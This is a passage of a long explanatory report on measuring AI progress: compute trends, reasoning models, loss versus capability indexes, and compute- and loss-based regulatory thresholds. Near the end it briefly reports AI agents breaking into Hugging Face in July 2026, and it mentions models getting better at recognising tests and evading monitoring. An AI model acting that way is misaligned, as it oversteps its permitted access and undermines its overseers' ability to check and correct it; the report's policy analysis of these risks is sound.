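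WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it had too little data from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

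### What a reader of the early trends could have expected

To forecast abilities from the trends published between 2018 and 2022, a reader had to predict compute from the date, loss from compute, and abilities from loss. The compute trend did not hold, and no formula existed for predicting abilities from loss.

Even someone who knew how much compute an ability required could have been wrong by years about when it would appear. Word in Context took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached that level by about September 2018, but PaLM, which did reach it, did not appear until April 2022. The required compute also varies between models. Three-digit addition appeared at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in GPT-3 and 10^23 in LaMDA, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such figures.

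An index combining benchmarks would have been more useful, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did not describe Epoch AI's method for building one until 2025. Even then, extending a straight line from earlier models would have given forecasts that were too low once reasoning models arrived.

The scaling laws gave good reason to expect broad improvement. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues predicted that companies would keep building larger models because the general gains were so dependable. But the scaling laws were not enough to forecast test scores. The 2021 contest opened more than a year after OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3, and its forecasters still expected MATH scores to rise by only six points in the first year. Google had also given Minerva extra training on mathematical text, so its score did not come from general scaling alone.

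Forecasts made a year ahead using recent results could be much more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, after listing the specific improvements he thought likely, such as larger models and better prompting. The actual results, 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, both fell near the middle of his ranges. He later noticed that he had forgotten to account for larger models also being trained on more data, which DeepMind had recommended four months before his forecast.

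## What did the measurements miss about reasoning models?

All four measurements from 2018 to 2022 described training, and none included the compute a model uses to answer a question. From September 2024, OpenAI and then its competitors made large gains by training models to reason at length before answering. This added little to training compute at first and could not change pretraining loss, which companies measure before reasoning training begins. On a combined index of test scores, OpenAI's models rose about 20 points in a year with almost no change in loss. Pretraining still mattered, though, and probably contributed much to the gains of 2026.

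### How reinforcement learning produces long reasoning

A pretrained language model can write out the steps of a calculation, but not reliably. To make it more reliable with reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write many attempts. A program checks the final answers. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and repeats the process on many other problems.

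Nobody has to specify how the model should reason. If attempts succeed more often when the model checks its work or abandons a bad approach, training makes those habits more common. In its summary of an interview with the researchers behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, Sequoia Capital describes backtracking and self-correction emerging when the model had more time to think. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar process in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning alone raised one version's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and the model's answers grew steadily longer during training.

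Longer answers help because they involve more computation. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters does about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, it does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and each new token can draw on the intermediate results already written down. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses as much compute as five billion such answers.

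The loss test doesn't allow for such reasoning, because it scores the model's immediate guess at each token. Suppose the test text contains "17 × 24 = 408". A model that gives 408 a low probability is penalized heavily, even if it would get the answer right after two lines of working. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

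### Ways to spend compute on an answer

Besides letting a model write a longer chain of reasoning, a developer can have it make many attempts and select one. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 20 is right is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20), but a person or a program still has to pick out a correct answer.

Picking out a correct attempt is easy when a program can check the answer, such as a formal proof or code with tests. Otherwise, the developer can train another model to score the attempts, or take the most common answer. Voting works if correct attempts give the same answer and wrong ones are scattered. If 40 per cent of attempts give the right answer and 45 per cent share the same mistake, more attempts make the vote more likely to select the mistake.

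Search uses the compute on partial solutions instead of finished ones. A program generates several possible next steps, estimates how promising each is, and explores the best ones further. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero choose their moves this way. A reasoning model does something similar within a single long text when it tries an approach, finds a problem and goes back.

### OpenAI's o1 results

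OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* plots the model's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, in a second graph, against the compute used when answering. In both graphs, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge observed that the gain from compute spent on answering was similar to the gain from training, or even larger. It interpreted the training graph as showing scaled-up pretraining, the older method, but OpenAI described the compute as reinforcement learning. Both graphs therefore showed uses of compute that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 had not covered.

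A straight line on a logarithmic scale means each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. If that number were 10, raising accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent would take 1,000 times as much compute. The line also has to flatten before it reaches 100 per cent. OpenAI did not put figures on the compute axes, so outsiders could see the shape of the relationship but not calculate how much compute a given gain required.

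The announcement also gave results for repeated attempts on the 2024 AIME:

| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from switching to o1, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning and wrote far longer answers. Voting on the answer with 64 times as much compute added only nine points.

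The best of these scores would have placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. OpenAI also reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming and answered a set of physics, biology and chemistry questions more accurately than people with PhDs.

A model's score can depend on how its answers are selected. A version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. OpenAI chose which of the model's many candidate programs to submit by testing and scoring them, and estimated that random choices would have earned only 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

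### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Developers now offer models with several levels of reasoning, so one model can have several scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists results for o3 at "high", GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens. GPT-5.5, from 2026, comes in Thinking and Pro versions. Pro uses more compute on each question, which makes it slower but more likely to be right, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited interview with an OpenAI researcher.

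Reinforcement learning has also grown to a large scale. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

Even so, a leading model can be trained with modest total compute. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. So either Mythos 5 was an exception or the outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for it is at least 13 times too high.

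Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and scored 147 on Epoch AI's index. The best score had reached 154 by the end of that November, so every model that advanced the frontier in 2026 clearly beat Grok 4, some with less than a fifth of its compute. Reasoning explains only part of this. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress in general, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

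### What was visible before 2022

OpenAI's 2018 chart included AlphaGo Zero, a system whose ability depended heavily on compute spent after training. DeepMind's 2017 paper gave it a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. With the same training compute but no search, its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. A player 2,130 points behind would expect to win about one game in 200,000.

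OpenAI noted in 2018 that companies used most of their neural-network compute to run models rather than train them. But it mentioned this only as a reason to think training compute could keep growing, since companies could repurpose those chips or afford to buy many more. It did not consider that companies might make a model more capable by using more compute each time they ran it.

Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and search compute in his 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained programs modelled on AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied how much they trained and how much they searched before each move. For the same playing strength, ten times as much training compute allowed about 15 times less search compute, until there was almost no search left to remove.

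The trade also works in reverse, so a program trained with a tenth of the compute could play as well by using 15 times as much compute per move. Whether that saves compute overall depends on how often people use the program. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and each answer takes 0.001. The alternative is to train with 100 units and spend 0.015 on each answer.

| Answers | More training | More compute per answer |
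|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,010 units | 250 units |
| 100,000 | 1,100 units | 1,600 units |

The break-even point is about 64,000 answers. Heavy spending on each answer therefore makes sense for a small number of hard, valuable problems, while a service that handles billions of routine requests has more reason to invest in training.

Jones measured his exchange rate in Hex, a game with simple rules and a clear winner, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same rate for language models. But he showed, three years before o1, that training compute could be a poor guide to ability when developers could also vary the compute used after training.

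### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's December 2026 article provides the most direct evidence that pretraining loss stopped tracking ability. It compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version combines Anthropic's own tests with public ones and uses Epoch AI's statistical method.

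In the article, Kaplan argues against relying on loss alone to limit AI development, and his company competes with OpenAI, so an independent check is useful. The table lists the losses and scores that 机器之心 reports alongside Epoch AI's own scores and uncertainty ranges.

| Model | Release | Loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (118–131) |
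| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (140–144) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131–139) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (144–149) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138–143) |

The two sets of scores agree to within about two points. On either one, o3 is far ahead of GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss. It is also well ahead of GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss, and Epoch AI's ranges for those two models do not overlap. (The Claude losses come from different test data, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's.)

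Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that, when the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. By that conversion, the 18-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in task length.

The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that OpenAI built both on the same base model, or on very similar ones. If so, the small size of OpenAI's test sample cannot explain the gap in ability, because any error would affect both models equally. The comparison with GPT-4.5 depends more on the quality of the sample, but GPT-4.5's lower loss is consistent with its larger size.

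Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o also gives a rough estimate of how much reasoning raised scores. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 on Anthropic's scale would have required the loss to fall by about 0.06, or 40 per cent of OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to its 2026 mathematics model. Two models are a weak basis for this estimate, and many of the tests in these indexes cover mathematics and programming, where reasoning helps most.

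The scores do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at high reasoning settings, while GPT-4o answered without a reasoning stage. The two effects are also hard to separate in principle, because a model needs the training to make good use of a long answer.

### Open models at a fixed loss

Downloadable models allow a broader test, because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. Ivanov fitted a formula to the 19 reasoning models described earlier, which ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The formula predicts a model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss, and it explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

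With loss held constant, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best score among open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so scores at a fixed loss improved 52 per cent as fast as the best score (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

Simple changes to the method made little difference to the estimate. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change it more, but 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error in every version.

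Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He especially doubts it would hold if companies agreed to limit loss, because they would then put all their effort into the remaining ways to improve. A company might also make its loss look higher than it should be. He gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

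Ivanov's estimate of the rate of gains at a fixed loss may be too low or too high. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the study misses the initial jump that came with reasoning. OpenAI's models gained about 20 points at almost the same loss in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, around three times the rate Ivanov found. The estimate could also be too high, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-model developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gains.

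### Does pretraining still matter?

About half of the improvement in Ivanov's open models was associated with lower loss, so pretraining was still relevant. Pachocki goes further and argues that the other methods used to build AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model helps apply it to a task.

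This fits how reinforcement learning works, because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a success. If a better base model solves it once in 100 attempts, the chance rises to 47 per cent. Better pretraining can therefore allow reinforcement learning to work on harder problems.

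The record for 2026 is more favourable to loss than the record for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in the same year that its models began to produce major mathematical results. Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, show ability rising as loss falls:

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Loss | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
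| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic has released, fits the same pattern, with a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4. But the relationship is loose. Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5 with hardly any change in loss, and Opus 5.5 scored higher than August's internal model despite having a worse loss. Later models also benefited from newer reinforcement learning, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining. The combined indexes also did not speed up as sharply as the improvement in OpenAI's loss.

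Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to reasoning and other later training, except for the larger GPT-4.5. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum page that its pseudonymous author still updates, points out that the 2024 acceleration in the best index scores happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was simply the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

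That is plausible, but Anthropic's pretraining also improved over the same period. Its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a faster monthly decline than over the previous two years. Most likely, both contributed. This also fits Kaplan's point, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

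### Which measurement would have caught the change?

Estimates of training compute would not have revealed the arrival of reasoning models. Developers had typically spent about 1 per cent as much compute on training after pretraining as on pretraining itself. Raising that to 10 per cent would have increased total training compute by only 9 per cent, far less than the error in most outside estimates. Researchers measuring algorithmic efficiency from test scores would have seen a sudden gain, but might have attributed all of it to better training, when part of it came from using more compute per answer.

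An index of test scores would have shown the change within months. The early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 130 to 140. That range overlapped with the one for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 132 in May. The full o1, released in December, was clearly higher at 142, with a range of 140 to 144. Epoch AI later found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But it developed the index only in 2025, so nobody could have used it to see the change at the time.

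The index also does not show where a gain came from. Figures on how companies divide their compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models could have given an earlier warning. They would have shown that a company was investing in a new method, though not how well it worked. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report compute allocation publicly, as one of three measurements.

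The most informative measurement would have been a graph of one model's test scores at several levels of compute per answer. It would have shown directly that ability no longer depended on training alone, and how much performance a user could gain by paying for longer reasoning. OpenAI published such a graph for o1, but only when it announced the model.

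## Which measurements were good guides to policy?

OpenAI based sound advice about academic computing on its compute trend, and the error in the doubling time did not affect the advice. Laws that apply above a fixed number of FLOP are much more sensitive to errors, and they have become less reliable as training methods have improved. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based partly on loss, which would fix one weakness of compute thresholds but introduce others.

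### Computing for universities

In the 2019 addendum to its compute analysis, OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive. It had already suggested to NIST, the US standards agency, that dedicated computing clusters could help academics and companies test the safety of AI systems together. In its post on efficiency, OpenAI said more specifically that governments should pay for computing so that academics could reproduce and extend companies' research.

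Congress took up a similar idea in a law enacted in January 2021. The law set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. OpenAI's chart was at most one influence, since Stanford University had also campaigned for a national research cloud. The task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot, using resources that government agencies and companies contributed. The pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by August 2025, but Congress had still not authorised the full programme by the end of 2025.

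The case for funding depended little on the 3.4-month figure, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a university spends the same amount on computing every year, and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation as the year before, the rate Epoch AI estimates.

| Yearly growth of the largest runs | How much further behind the university is after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Moore's law) | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
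| 4.2-fold (measured after 2018) | 3.1 times | 290 times |
| 11.5-fold (3.4-month doubling) | 8.5 times | 45,000 times |

The university falls badly behind at either of the two higher rates. In Hernandez's terms, the decision boundary is growth by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and every estimate since 2018 has been far above it.

How much to spend is a harder question. The task force's plan comes to about $430 million a year, less than the estimated $500 million cost of training Grok 4 once, so even at full size the programme could not have let academics reproduce the largest training runs. But academics can check much industry research for far less money. The 2024 studies that found the errors in OpenAI's advice on model size used only small models.

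### Four thresholds and what they trigger

Under a compute threshold, a developer takes on extra legal duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed number. The main thresholds are in a US executive order, the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
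| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and securing the model against theft | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026 |
| California, SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Publishing a report on each new model and reporting critical incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
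| New York, RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European rule is the most flexible. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category, or change the threshold. The European compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

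Neither number came from evidence that models become dangerous at that point. In October 2023, 10^26 FLOP was more than any known model had used in training, and GPT-4 had already used about twice the EU figure. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the executive order never applied to a released model. President Trump revoked it four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, the first model thought to have passed 10^26. However, much of Grok 3's training must have taken place while the order was in force.

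The growth rate matters a great deal for a rule of this kind. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, as in the 2018 trend, the largest run would have passed 10^26 in the autumn of 2022. An official who relied on that trend would have thought the threshold was out of date a year before the order. At 4-fold growth a year from GPT-3, the largest run would have passed 10^26 in July 2024, about seven months before Grok 3.

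### How many models are above each line?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how the number will grow.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | 0 |
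| June 2025 | more than 30 | at least 1 (Grok 3) |
| End of 2028 (forecast, 90 per cent interval) | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

There is no reliable public count for December 2026, because most companies keep their training compute secret. Outside estimates can also be badly wrong. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish as saying that people generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. A count that assumed every leading model of 2026 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs would have wrongly included most of that year's Claude models.

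Even a good compute estimate may not show whether a particular model is above a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which puts it almost exactly at the 10^26 threshold. Outside researchers therefore can't determine which side of the threshold it is on, though OpenAI can.

### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

As training methods improve, developers can use less compute to match an earlier model's capabilities, so a model that would once have been above a compute threshold can stay below it. How fast this happens depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which is very uncertain. The table shows the compute needed to match a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP to train.

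| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (the 2020 estimate) | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as in the middle row, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach takes about 10^24 two years later. At that rate, a compute threshold weakens by a factor of 27 in three years. An official who used the 2020 estimate would have expected a factor of five.

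As budgets grow and computation gets cheaper, more developers cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold with models that are far from the best. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run of that size would cost only about $10 million.

These two problems call for opposite corrections. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. By December 2026, they would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 to keep covering models of the same ability, assuming that efficiency improves threefold a year. Covering only models as close to the frontier as before would instead mean raising it to about 7.4 × 10^26, assuming that the largest training runs grow 4.2-fold a year. Because these thresholds differ by a factor of 2,000, a legislature has to decide whether to regulate a level of ability or the leading developers.

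### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also points out that training methods differ in how much ability they add per unit of compute, with reasoning training as the main example. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 10 per cent on reinforcement learning. The total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training can replace nine tenths of pretraining compute, so the model could perform like an older one pretrained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Including reinforcement learning in the legal total does not help much, because a small amount of it can add so much ability.

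None of the four rules counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. One customer might ask for a quick reply, while another runs the same model a thousand times on one problem and keeps the best attempt. The second customer has a more capable system with the same training compute. If anyone can download the model, its developer cannot control how much compute other people use to run it.

If a regulator added the compute used for answers to the total, it would mostly be measuring popularity. A weak chatbot with a billion users would soon pass a threshold that a very capable model used secretly by one company might not. Testing the model at several levels of reasoning would be more informative, but is only possible after training.

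### The debate over thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Many small models already outperformed much larger, older ones, and techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model with little extra training compute. She recommended adjusting thresholds according to the models released each year and combining them with other measures of risk.

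Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that it is a crude proxy for risk, but argued that developers can estimate it before training starts, that it is cheap to measure, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. They therefore proposed using it as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination. They recommended using other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, to determine which safety measures its developer has to take.

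Their disagreement is partly about what thresholds are for. Hooker's examples are strong evidence against treating 10^25 or 10^26 as the point where danger begins, but Heim and Koessler did not propose that. A first filter still has to catch the dangerous models, though. If it also catches harmless ones, the second stage can clear them, but nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter misses.

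A moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that only 14 to 16 models a year would exceed it. But it would miss more of the leading models that developers had trained efficiently. If the largest run reached 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and exclude any leading model trained with less.

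Another proposal is to regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger based on a company's total spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Such a rule would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and models that a company uses only internally. It would suit companies' current use of compute better than a rule about single training runs would. But it could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

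By late 2026, the US debate was about how much training compute should bring a model under regulation. Anthropic had supported California's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish explained the change by disclosing how many of the year's Claude models fell below 10^26. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left that incident outside regulation.

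David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October he said Anthropic had written a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he said that 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times less compute than the leading models used, and that the costs could give large companies an advantage over smaller competitors (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

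McCandlish's disclosure four days later undermines the claim about a factor of 100, because it showed that several frontier models were less than ten times above the proposed line. Sacks has a stronger argument about the future, since a well-funded start-up can already afford 10^25 FLOP and the price falls every year. A revenue test like California's would address much of that objection. The evidence therefore favours 10^25 over 10^26 as a first filter, provided that the first duties are light and small companies are exempt from the expensive ones.

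McCandlish expects lowering the threshold to burden his company, Anthropic, more than most others, because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

The newest proposal would use loss instead of compute. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November 2026, he suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example he gave was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage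 in full.

One reason given for a limit on loss is that, as loss falls, models may gain abilities nobody has thought to test for. Such a limit would not require anyone to predict a particular dangerous ability. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable, and models to become better at recognising tests.

Loss has an advantage over training compute as a basis for limits on AI models. If a developer discovers a pretraining method that is three times as efficient, it can build a better model without passing a compute threshold, but the improvement will show up in the loss. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Scaling laws could help enforce a limit on loss, because a developer could use small training runs to forecast whether a large one would cross it.

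Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them.

1. Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's test would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.
2. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. This would make it possible to avoid the limit at almost no cost.
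3. Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods. In addition to loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has separately begun to report how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents.

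Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into more tokens than OpenAI's does, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but the second model's tokenizer produces 30 per cent more tokens, a loss of 0.76 per token for the first is equivalent to 0.58 for the second. A lower limit of 0.70 would allow the first and forbid the second. OpenAI employees replied that the proposal was not that specific and that adjusting for tokenizers is easy. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of text would solve most of the problem.

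The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, judged a simple version of the proposal to be good but weaker than the alternatives. The group's main concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) is that improvements would accumulate while a limit was in place. If efficiency kept growing threefold a year during an 18-month limit, developers would have methods about five times as efficient as the ones they were using, and could apply them as soon as the limit ended. Someone could also steal those methods and use them before then.

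Larsen and colleagues doubt that a limit on pretraining would be enough for long. Further training may already be able to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build better systems. Enforcement would also require skilled auditors to inspect training methods and data, and perhaps to train a model further to reveal abilities that its developer had hidden. Even then, the auditors might not be able to tell whether a company that changed its training objective was cheating or had a good technical reason.

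They still favour the limit if a reasonable third party administers it. The alternatives have similar side effects. Companies that agreed to move computing capacity away from research could later move it back. If they delayed releases, more capable models would build up inside the companies. A delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

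Ivanov's study of open models suggests that a limit on loss would, at most, roughly halve the pace of progress if the study's result applied to the leading companies.

Most of the evidence again comes from companies with a stake in the outcome, as Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021. OpenAI proposes to limit loss, while Anthropic prefers broader measures of ability. Neither company has published everything an outsider would need to compare the two approaches. A shared test run by an independent body would be useful even without agreement on a limit.

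### Direction, usable numbers and false precision

The two doubling times were most useful to policymakers as guides to the direction of change. The compute trend correctly showed that the largest experiments were moving beyond what universities could run. The efficiency trend correctly showed that reproducing a given ability would take less and less compute, so any rule tied to a fixed amount of compute would need regular revision. Both conclusions would hold even if the estimated rates were far off.

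Some numbers were accurate enough to use directly. A developer can calculate the compute of its own training run well enough to know whether it has legal duties, unless the run is very close to the legal threshold. It can also forecast pretraining loss if it keeps its methods fixed. Since 2018, 4- to 5-fold annual growth in the compute of the largest training runs has been a reasonable basis for planning, although individual milestones have arrived months later than that rate implied.

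The 3.4-month figure was falsely precise when people used it as a forecast, as Brockman did before a House committee. Compute thresholds have the same fault when people treat them as measures of danger. The EU and California set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and neither could cite a measurement showing that its choice was right.

A limit on loss could repeat the mistake. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He did not propose that range as a limit, but any limit would need a comparable number. A tokenizer that produced 5 per cent fewer tokens would shift a loss of 0.70 by nearly twice the width of that range.
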